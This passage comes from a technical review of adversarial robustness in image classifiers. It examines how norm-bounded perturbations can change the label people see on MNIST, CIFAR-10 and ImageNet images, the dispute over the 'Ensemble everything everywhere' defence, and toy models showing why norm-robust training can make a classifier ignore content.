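where G_c(z) is the reconstruction and σ a fixed scale. The first term is a squared ℓ2 distance between pixels. So although the model works from class to image, as a causal account would, it still compares images by pixel distance. A short stroke that turns one digit into another adds little to that distance. Binary-ABS also rounds the pixels first, which removes most changes of 0.3 or 0.4 before the model sees them. This probably explains its scores of 0% and 8%.

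The percentages in the 0.3 column are imprecise because they cover only the 21 images that changed label. The undefended network was right on seven of these and the ℓ∞-trained network on none. If neither network had an advantage, the same one would be right on all seven about once in 64 tries, so this is reasonable evidence of a difference. The 14% for ABS is only three images and is hardly distinguishable from zero.

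The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 examples and none of the ℓ∞ examples, no better than the ℓ∞-trained network on either set. Comparing a ResNet-18 with models of quite different designs therefore cannot show that the defences caused the difference.

The table also measures only one kind of error, so the undefended network's higher scores don't make it the better classifier overall. The table leaves out altered digits that people still read as before, where keeping the original answer is correct. An undefended network may change its answer on some of those too, and ordinary attacks can fool it on nearly every image.

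### What a proof of robustness establishes

CROWN-IBP replaces the search for successful attacks with a calculation. Its simpler ingredient, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of values that each pixel can take within the ball and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At the last layer the calculation gives a lower bound on

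m_j = (score of the dataset label y) − (score of class j)

for every other class j. If all these bounds are above zero, no image in the ball can receive any label but y.

The ranges are usually wider than necessary, because the method treats a and b as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. Zhang and colleagues add a second, tighter bound, computed backwards from the output, which keeps training stable in its early stages. At radius 0.4 on MNIST, the proof fails for between 12.06% and 12.74% of test images with their largest network, depending on the training settings. This share is called the verified error. The network therefore keeps the dataset label throughout the ball for at least 87% of test images. The version with the lowest verified error failed on 9.47% of images under a strong attack, so its robust error, as usually defined, lies between 9.47% and 12.06%.

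Tramèr and colleagues ran the pre-trained model on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4, including those whose human label had not changed. The model gave the original test label on 96% of them. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% according to the section that describes the experiment, or 60% according to the introduction.

People saw a new digit in 37 of the 100 images, but the model departed from the original label on only four. It therefore agreed with people on between 59% and 67% of the images, depending on which four those were, and matched people's new label on at most four of the 37 changed digits.

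The model agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made examples. This score mainly reflects how many digits the researcher managed to change, because the model seems to have kept the original label almost everywhere and people still saw the original digit in about 12% of the images. Tramèr and colleagues call the score no better than chance, which is true for ten classes but could wrongly suggest that the model guessed at random.

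The proof still establishes that for 87% of test images, the model outputs y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4. But y may not be the right label for every such x′, because the calculation uses no information about how people would label the images. If people would label one of these x′ differently, the proof guarantees that the model misclassifies it.

If 88% of test digits can become another digit within 0.4, and the proof holds for 87%, then at least 75% fall into both groups. Each of these digits has an altered image within the radius that the model is certain to label differently from people. This estimate assumes that the 50 hand-altered digits are typical of the test set. If only 75% of test digits could become another digit, the overlap would still be at least 62%.

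### Vulnerability rises with the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested more fairly whether the training itself causes the problem by keeping the network design fixed and varying only the radius. They adversarially trained one series of networks with ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested it on the ℓ∞ examples. They trained a second series with ℓ1 radii from 0 to 15 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes) and tested it on the ℓ0 examples, because the ℓ0 norm is hard to train against directly.

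In both series, networks trained with a larger radius generally agreed less often with people. The one exception was the ℓ∞ network trained at 0.4, which agreed with people slightly more often than some others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even networks trained at ℓ∞ radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one.

This result goes beyond the argument about ε\*(x), which implies errors only on changed digits inside the ball used in training. Training at 0.1 or 0.2 does not require a network to keep its answer at 0.3, where the altered digits lie, yet networks trained this way kept their original answer on these digits more often than the undefended network did. Choosing a small radius therefore does not prevent the problem, at least on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues attribute it to features that predict the dataset's labels without determining which digit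 people see.

Resistance to ordinary attacks does not extend beyond the training distance in the same way. Madry and colleagues found that a network trained at 0.3 has no robustness at 0.4. The two findings are compatible because they concern different directions in pixel space. At the same distance, a network can be too sensitive to changes in a direction that people ignore and not sensitive enough to changes in one that matters to them.

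A later experiment by another group supports the link with training. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained one network design in several ways and tested the resulting networks on the hand-made digits that Tramèr and colleagues published. They also generated 500 new examples with the automated attack, asked ten people to label them, and used them for training.

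| Training | Unmodified digits | Under ordinary attack (ℓ∞, 0.3) | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, plus the 500 relabelled digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training reduced the network's agreement with people by 22 percentage points. Adding the relabelled digits recovered more than half of that loss but lowered ordinary robustness by about 10 points. These scores cannot be compared with those in the earlier model table, which covered only automated examples that had changed the human label.

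When Rauter and colleagues continued training the ordinary network on examples labelled by the attack algorithm, its accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 7.9%, whereas with human labels it stayed at 95.0%. They conclude that the algorithm does not determine the labels correctly. This fits the human study, where many of the automated attacks had failed to change what people saw.

The later experiment reuses the digits that one researcher altered by hand, so it does not independently check the test images. It also uses the same dataset, with a radius almost ten times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. Neither experiment measures how often people would change their label within the much smaller budgets that researchers use for photographs.

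## Label changes within common budgets on natural images

The MNIST attacks moved pixels by 0.3 or 0.4 of their range. The usual ℓ∞ budgets for photographs are far smaller, at 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Researchers mostly adopted such limits without testing them on people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms fit human perception. The rest gave no justification.

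The experiments on this question use different norms and image sizes, so a common scale helps in comparing their budgets. Dividing the ℓ2 length of a perturbation by the square root of the number of values gives its root-mean-square (RMS) change, roughly the typical change to one value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, whose square root is about 55.4, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an RMS change of up to 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an RMS change of up to 8/255, reached when every value changes by the full amount.

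### Early signs at larger budgets

Besides changing a goldfinch into a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry at a distance of 22. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm leaves the crab easy to see. They expect such cases in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object requires only a small ℓ2 change.

If the photographs have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, these distances amount to RMS changes of about 12/255 and 14/255. Neither edit would then fit within the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which limits the ℓ2 length to 6.1 on an image of that size. That budget also excludes the large changes to single values that swapping an object requires.

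Tramèr and colleagues also mention an ℓ∞ example, a cat that a perturbation of 16/255 makes look like a shower curtain print. The picture comes from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* by Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), who attacked networks with the kind of generated pattern that film and game studios use to draw wood or marble. One pattern, limited to 16/256, changed a network's top answer from "tabby" to "shower curtain", which got a probability of 0.236, although tabby and tiger cat together still had 0.279. Co and colleagues report only the network's output and assume that such a small change keeps the original label. The example is therefore not evidence about how people would label the image, and its budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet.

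Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people to classify original and attacked images. For each norm, they took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and made two attacked versions of each, at the same distance from the original and against the same adversarially trained network. The versions differed in structural similarity to the original, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, which they kept high in one and reduced in the other. Separate groups of participants saw the originals and each attacked set. Each person chose one of ten classes for 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

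| Images shown | Accuracy, ℓ2 distance 6 | Confidence | Accuracy, ℓ∞ distance 0.1 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 93% | 4.31 | 91% | 4.45 |
| Attacked, similarity kept high | 89% | 4.37 | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attacked, similarity pushed down | 57% | 2.97 | 36% | 3.04 |

Two attacked images at the same distance can affect people very differently. But an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, about 25/255, is three times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

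The drop in confidence also matters, because low accuracy alone doesn't show whether participants saw a different class or were unsure what they saw. When the same team altered MNIST digits by hand, participants gave the original label 3% of the time and were still confident (4.19), so they were clearly reading a different digit. On CIFAR-10, many participants seem to have been unsure what they were looking at.

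### AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the 8/255 budget directly. They first trained a robust network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. It correctly classified 93.68% of clean test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The AutoAttack result was a record in 2024, up from 71.07%.

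On the 10,000 test images, a score of 73.71% leaves 2,629 errors. The network misclassified about 632 of these images even without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence, and GPT-4 served as a fourth judge. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their overall results imply that they gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average. GPT-4 did so for 44%.

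Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if its original label no longer fits. They count an image as valid if at least two of four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Accepting the original label from any single judge would let in lucky guesses. If four judges chose at random among ten classes, at least one would be right 34% of the time, while two or more would be right only 5% of the time. Under the rule they chose, 1,902 images are valid and 727 (7.3% of the whole test set) are invalid.

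The count could be wrong in either direction. An image of a horse stays valid if one person confidently sees a horse and the other two confidently see a dog, so "valid" does not mean that most people see the original class. The rule also takes no account of the clean versions, so an image that people could not recognise before the attack may count as invalid even though the attack did no harm.

### Content replaced and content erased

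In 39% of the 727 invalid images, or about 284, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the clean pictures lack. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. They call the rest ambiguous, because people could not make out a clear object in them.

A deceptive image has a new oracle label, whereas an ambiguous one is labeled ⊥. Only the deceptive images, about 2.8% of the test set, show that the class-changing distance ε\*(x) is at most 8/255. The true share of images within that distance is probably higher, because AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the network and finds ones that also fool people only by accident.

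The network's prediction on the deceptive images changed along with the label people gave, so these images are not invariance-based adversarial examples. They expose a fault in robust accuracy, which counts the network as wrong on an image where its prediction matches the judgment of most people.

The study could not have found invariance-based examples, because the team labelled only images on which the network's prediction differed from the dataset label. If AutoAttack changed what people would see in any of the other 7,371 images, the network kept the old label and was scored as correct. Tramèr and colleagues measured these errors on MNIST, but how many occur on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 remains unknown.

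### What happens to the scores

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which changes the network's score to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. They also estimate an average person's score by adding the number of attacked images that people labelled correctly to the 7,371 that the network got right. This assumes that people would label all 7,371 correctly.

| | All images | Invalid images removed |
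|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference, in points | 16.75 | 16.97 |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. Invalid images help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but not why the network does worse than people. The comparison also favours people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because AutoAttack generated these images to fool the network and nobody ran an equivalent attack on the human judges.

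The deceptive images have a correct answer, so the benchmark could keep them and remove only the ambiguous ones. If it also counted the network as right on the deceptive images, the network's score would be about 80.1%.

The attack explains only part of the 9.5 points by which the average person falls short of a perfect score. People scored 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the clean score, they must have mislabelled between 300 and 400 of the clean images. So three or four of those 9.5 points would remain without any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues sometimes put the share of invalid data at roughly 10%, which matches the human shortfall, but their own rule gives 7.3%.

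The study had only three human judges, all from the team that ran it, and they knew they were looking at attacked images. The web page they used also showed them how often they had been right and how often they agreed with the network. The team has put some of the images into a public quiz so that others can check the labels. For now, the exact figures are less reliable than the basic finding that some attacks at 8/255 change what people see.

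### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The second piece of evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. For synthetic images of perfect quality they estimate E = 0.48. They convert losses to accuracies with a straight line,

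accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L,

which gives a ceiling of 89.8%, very close to the 90.46% estimated for people.

The match is less close than it appears. A second version of the law, which fits the lower-quality training data better, has E = 0.52, and the same line then gives 86.8%. Both figures are for an attack that is slightly weaker than AutoAttack and typically gives scores about one point higher. They also assume the straight line continues beyond the networks anyone has trained.

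The two ceilings also measure different things. The scaling law concerns networks that are each tested on attacks built against them, while the human estimate concerns images built against one particular network. AutoAttack would produce different images against a stronger network, and people might find those harder or easier. Still, both estimates are consistent with scores leveling off below 100%, as they should if some test images have no correct answer or have one that the benchmark marks as wrong. According to the scaling law, even human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

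Invalid images can also arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still label this image as a horse.

### Larger photographs and brief glances

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and people mislabel some of them even without an attack, so small changes may have an unusually large effect on them. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values each. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

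Gaziv and colleagues focused mainly on perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30, because random noise of that length does not affect what people see. Two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart. A length of 30 corresponds to an RMS change of about 20/255.

They built the perturbations by following the gradients of a "guide" network. One guide was an ordinary ResNet-50, and three others were ResNet-50s adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations only had to move the guide's prediction away from the original category, while others had to move it to a category chosen in advance.

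Perturbations of length 30, made with the guide trained at a budget of 3, moved about 90% of people's answers off the original category and 60% onto the chosen one. Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people, and neither did blending in a real picture of the chosen category up to the same length.

The 60% figure is more informative than the 90% figure. Participants could not answer "none of these", so anyone who saw nothing recognisable had to guess among nine categories. Guessing would hit the chosen category only 11% of the time, so a rate of 60% means that people often saw the new content. The attacks could have produced the 90% figure just by erasing the content, because people who guessed would miss the original category 89% of the time.

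The disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time does not seem to explain the result. The starting picture did not matter much either. People chose the target category 55% of the time when the perturbation started from arbitrary online photographs and 70% when it started from pure noise, although the images made from noise were unconvincing for some categories.

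A length of 30 is nevertheless well outside the usual limits. It is ten times the budget used to train the best guide and about five times the greatest ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows. Gaziv and colleagues also rank the guides by the smallest budget at which more than 10% of answers change to the target. They give a value of 9 for the best guide, which would be much closer to common budgets. However, the ranking also includes values of 47 and 196, and the calculation is supposed to cover only budgets up to 30, so it is unclear how to interpret the 9.

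For photographs of this size, the experiment shows that people's labels are less stable than their responses to random noise would suggest, but not that the labels change within the usual ImageNet perturbation budget.

### Why the attacked network matters

An attack favours the changes that most affect the output of the network guiding it, relative to their size. Ordinary networks respond strongly to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can exploit those patterns while people still see the same object with a little noise on top. Adversarial training removes much of this response, so an attacker has to alter other features to change a robust network's answer. Bartoldson and colleagues describe attacks on their network that alter edges, textures and colours, which people also rely on.

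The same is true of the two toy classifiers. An attack on sign(x₁ + 4x₃) can succeed without changing the human label, but any successful attack on sign(x₁) changes it.

The choice of guide affects only which images in the ball an attacker finds. Even if people withstand every attack built with an ordinary network, other images in the same ball may still have a different label. Gaziv and colleagues demonstrate this, since their ordinary and robust guides had the same budget but only the robust ones led to images that people relabelled.

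Invalid images should therefore also make up a growing share of attack successes as networks improve. An attacker can usually fool a weak network without changing the features that people rely on. When a network relies on those same features, the attacks that still succeed will more often mislead people too, and robust accuracy will count more correct answers as errors.

The guide network trained at a budget of 3 disrupted people's answers more effectively than the one trained at 10, and the one trained at 1 was the least effective of the three. Robust networks are still more sensitive than people. Gaziv and colleagues needed perturbations about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted the answers of a second network trained in the same way as the guide.

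### A disputed defence

A dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published in 2024, raised the question of whether a successful attack is always a model's mistake. The defence gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Small classifiers attached to the network's internal layers each score every class, and a final rule combines the scores so that no single layer can determine the answer. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a blank image to push the output towards "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, cat-like features appeared, which suggested that the network uses features that people also recognise.

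The first version of an outside evaluation reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20, which is large enough to hide the image under noise.

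The evaluators acknowledged the mistake and repeated the test within the proper limit. In the corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues still find the defence weak. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but their stronger attacks reduced these scores to 11% and 14%. They mainly did this by building the perturbations against a version of the defence that averages the layers' scores, because the original rule for combining the scores makes the gradients nearly useless to an attacker. They used 100 test images from each dataset. Fort had measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test, but with a larger version of the defence.

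Fort's second point was that attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024 he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people chose "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea, as the model had.

This is an anecdote about two selected pictures, and a short list of options makes some answers more likely. It agrees with the more systematic results of Bartoldson and colleagues, but it is not enough to discount the defence's low score. On CIFAR-10, the attacks cut accuracy from 89% on clean images to 11%, succeeding on nearly eight images in ten. People would have to relabel most of those images for the defence to count as robust, and neither side counted how many they would. Zhang and colleagues examined some of their own attacks and found that certain perturbations were interpretable,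 such as one that turned "cat" into "dog", while others were not. Even an interpretable perturbation need not change the label people would give. It may show a dog's features when magnified but be too faint to make people see a dog in the finished picture.

### Noticing a change

Researchers often justify small budgets by saying that people cannot perceive the changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested this with 330 participants and photographs of birds. Each participant saw ten photographs, each in its original form and with attacks of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and was asked only whether each of the 50 images had been altered.

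Participants missed most of the smallest changes, but they detected more than half of the attacks at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so people who aren't expecting an attack would probably detect fewer.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how often the label changed, because nobody asked the participants what kind of bird they saw. An image with visible noise can still clearly show a sparrow. The label can also change without the viewer noticing that the image was altered. Someone who sees a deceptive CIFAR-10 image without the clean version may take it for an ordinary picture of a dog and have no reason to suspect that the original showed a horse.

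If people cannot tell an attacked image from the original even side by side, they have no basis for labeling them differently. A budget small enough to keep the two indistinguishable is therefore safe, although it may be much stricter than necessary. Sharif and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, from labels to similarity. They held that two images are definitely dissimilar if separate groups label them differently, and probably similar if the groups agree.

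Ordinary networks fail even at budgets where the label is hardly in doubt. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiments, attacks of 1/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%. The best of the adversarially trained networks they compared scored 51% at this budget. The same training method gave 27% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. Label changes can distort the scores of the strongest CIFAR-10 models, but they cannot explain why an ordinary network fails on nearly every photograph after a change that most people miss.

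## Why training for norm robustness can make a model ignore content

A network can classify nearly all ordinary MNIST test digits correctly, yet still assign the same label to an image after someone changes the digit into a different one. This is surprising because a network that ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 should also confuse ordinary 3s and 5s. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this combination to two properties of the dataset.

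### How a model can be too robust and still accurate

Suppose every image has the same class-changing distance ε\*, and someone trains a model to give the same answer for all images within a larger radius ε of each training image. The model can fit its training data perfectly only if training images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the image halfway between two of them would be within ε of both and need both labels. If two are within ε of each other, the training images themselves would need both labels.

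A model can fit MNIST while ignoring some changes of content. The digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so two different digits usually differ in some pixel by nearly the full range. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset prepared in this way might not contain the altered digits from their attack. If so, a model could get those digits wrong without making any errors on the training data.

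The model must also be right on new images, so it needs some feature that predicts the dataset label and survives large perturbations. Such a feature is overly robust if it does not determine what people see. The paper's example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. An 8 takes a lot of ink, so on MNIST a high count is a fairly good sign of an 8, but a thickly drawn 1 can also have a high count, and people still see a 1. The count also survives ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4, because a pixel near 0 or 1 stays on the same side of 0.5.

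### A model with one true feature and one misleading one

Tramèr and colleagues turn this idea into a small classification task. Each input has d + 2 features, which depend on a hidden value z:

z = −1 or +1, with equal probability

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x₃, …, x₍d+2₎ ~ N(z/√d, k)

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The oracle label is the sign of x₁, so the other features have no effect on what people see. The number k sets how closely those features follow z. With k = 100, x₂ equals z only 50.5% of the time. Each of the remaining features is even weaker. If d is 10,000, its mean shifts by only 0.01 in either direction, while its standard deviation is 10.

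People who prepare a dataset discard odd images and tidy the rest. Tramèr and colleagues represent this "sanitization" by lowering k to 1 + α, for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ equals z 95.5% of the time, so it is now a good predictor of the label, although people still use only x₁ to decide the label. The dataset also contains labelling mistakes, so its label y differs from the oracle label with a small probability δ.

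The table compares two classifiers for α = 0.1 and δ = 1%. The first three columns give robust accuracy, which measures agreement with the dataset label. The last column gives agreement with the oracle when the attacker may choose any input in the ball.

| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁) | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
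| sign(x₂) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0% |

The proof for the second row starts from the fact that x₂ is always −1 or +1. No change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so the classifier's answer stays the same. But a change of just over 0.5 can move x₁ across zero and give the input the opposite oracle label, so an attacker can always find an input in the ball on which sign(x₂) and the oracle disagree. Ranking the two classifiers by robust accuracy at 0.99 would favor the one that ignores content entirely.

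### What the label noise is for

The same task is meant to show why ordinary models are too sensitive. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the most accurate classifier on the dataset takes a weighted sum of all the features, with weights of about 1/√d on the weak ones. An attacker who moves each of the d weak features by c/√d then shifts the sum by about

d × (1/√d) × (c/√d) = c.

A large enough constant c changes the answer, but the change to each feature shrinks towards zero as d grows. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small changes.

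The argument has a gap. Without label noise, x₁ would determine the dataset label exactly, and a classifier could learn the oracle's rule. Tramèr and colleagues add the noise to prevent this, and call it a technicality. But a classifier can still learn the rule, because their definition makes the label mistakes independent of the features. Once x₁ is known, the other features give no further information about y, so the most accurate classifier is still sign(x₁), which withstands every change below 0.5.

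A small fix is to put the errors into x₁. If y always equals z and x₁ has the wrong sign with probability δ, the other features help on exactly the inputs where x₁ is wrong, so the best classifier gives them some weight. Tramèr and colleagues mention another option, making x₁ hard for certain classifiers to learn. That seems closer to real images, where the shape of a digit is a more complicated feature than the amount of ink.

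The proof about sign(x₂) has a smaller error. It puts the accuracy above 1 − α/2, or 95%, but it leaves out the labelling mistakes, which lower the figure to 94.5%. Neither problem changes the conclusion about overly-robust features.

### Size in pixels counts, not meaning

At large radii, x₂ is more robust than x₁ only because its two values are 2 apart and those of x₁ are 1 apart. Norm robustness therefore favours features that make large differences to the pixels, and these may be style features. Here x₂ is a style feature, since changing it alone never changes the oracle label. It correlates with content because of how the dataset was prepared.

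The task does not fully explain the MNIST results. In the task, sign(x₁) has the higher robust accuracy at any radius below 0.5, so a model has no reason to switch to x₂. Yet on MNIST, networks trained at radii below 0.1 already ignored changes of digit more often than an undefended network did. One likely reason is that training minimises a loss, which depends on how far an attack moves the model's output, not just on whether the answer changes.

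Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked this out for linear regression. The value to be predicted depends only on "core" features. Other features, which they call spurious, are correlated with the core ones but have no influence of their own. If σ² is the model's ordinary expected squared error, an attack with budget ε raises the expected loss to

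c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where θ is the list of the model's weights, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest the attack can move the prediction. The norm in it is the dual of the attacker's norm: the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks, their Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks, and the largest weight for ℓ1 attacks.

Suppose a core and a spurious feature always have the same value, so a model can use either one equally well. The table shows how far an attack moves the prediction. In the last row, the spurious feature instead has three times the scale of the core feature, so it needs only a third of the weight.

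| Where the model puts its weight | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the core feature | ε | ε | ε |
| Half on each | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |
| All on the larger spurious feature | 0.33ε | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a model that uses the spurious feature as well as the core one forces the attacker to split the budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature at once, so spreading its weight across both doesn't help the model unless the spurious feature is larger. In numerical examples with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on the spurious features grew with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it grew only after they scaled those features up. This can happen with budgets too small to change the label, so it could explain the effect of small training radii on MNIST.

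They then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets that measure how much a model depends on backgrounds and other context. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, and the effect was stronger for ℓ2 training than for ℓ∞ training, as the theory predicts. A background often covers most of a photograph, so an ℓ2 attacker may need a large perturbation to disguise it.

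More recent work shows that norm training can also have the opposite effect. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) replace adversarial training with a two-stage version that is easier to analyse. They train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the data to fool it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They test this second classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

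The outcome depends on how well each feature separates the classes, measured as the squared distance from the centre of the data to a class average, relative to the spread within the class. When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on it over a wide range of conditions. When the correlation was very strong, they did so only if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one. Standard adversarial training on the same artificial data gave similar results. All the data came from normal distributions, so how often photographs meet these conditions is still unknown. The result still fits the rest of the evidence, since a norm constraint favours whichever feature is hardest to disturb, which is sometimes content.

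### A classifier that ignores ten of 500 dimensions

A model can also ignore content without being trained for norm robustness, and ordinary test data may not reveal it. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with a task from Gilmer and others, in which a classifier must tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space. A classifier can label every point correctly by checking whether its distance from the centre is above or below 1.15.

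Jacobsen and colleagues study a classifier that computes this distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates:

D(x) = sign(‖x₁, …, x₄₉₀‖₂ − b).

The classifier outputs "inner" if the result is negative and "outer" if it is positive. The threshold b is midway between the largest value for training points on the inner sphere and the smallest value for those on the outer sphere. For a random point, the ten missing coordinates hold about 2% of the squared length. The classifier therefore measures a distance of about 0.99 for inner points and 1.29 for outer ones, and it classifies nearly 100% of test points correctly.

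An attacker can exploit the missing coordinates in two ways.

- Starting from an inner point, leave the 490 visible coordinates alone and stretch the other ten until the total length is 1.3. The point now lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier still answers "inner". This is an invariance-based example, and for a typical point it takes an ℓ2 change of about 0.70.
- Starting from an outer point, shrink the visible coordinates until their length falls below b, and stretch the hidden ones so that the point stays on the outer sphere. The correct label is the same as before, but the classifier changes its answer. This is a sensitivity-based example, and it takes a change of about 0.47.

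Each attack works on only one of the spheres. A point on the inner sphere has a total length of 1, so its visible part cannot exceed b, about 1.14. For the same reason, an outer point that moves to the inner sphere always gets the new label. A test with only one kind of attack would show the classifier failing on one class and perfect on the other, although both failures come from the same ten coordinates.

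Random points almost never have much of their length in ten particular coordinates, so a larger test set of the same kind would not expose the fault. The attacks expose it because they use the true rule for the two classes. A remedy for images likewise has to add information that the dataset lacks about what people see, and the proposals differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Augmentation over known invariances

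Researchers often know that some changes never affect the label. In the task of Tramèr and colleagues, someone who knew that only x₁ matters could randomize all the other features during training. The classifier sign(x₂) would then be right only half the time. A model trained at a radius of 0.99 would have no misleading feature to rely on, so it would score poorly instead of scoring well for the wrong reason.

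They tried this on MNIST by training networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit slightly and then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation. For each digit, the attacker samples ten combinations of rotation and shift, runs a 40-step attack from each, and keeps the result that harms the network most. At radii of 0.25 and above, training worked only if the radius started smaller and increased gradually.

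With rotations and shifts added to training, robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the radius grew, which is desirable at radii where people would relabel many of the digits. The networks also agreed with people on altered digits more often than networks trained without these movements. But those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. Rotations and shifts cover only a few of the ways a digit's appearance can vary. For example, they leave the amount of ink nearly unchanged, so a network can still use it to classify digits.

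This remedy needs a list of style variables and a way to change each one without changing the content. It needs no new human labels, but it protects only against misleading features that someone thought to list.

### Training on relabelled digits

People's labels for images near the boundary between classes are another source of information. When Rauter and colleagues added their 500 relabelled digits to adversarial training, the results depended heavily on how they combined the digits with the adversarial examples.

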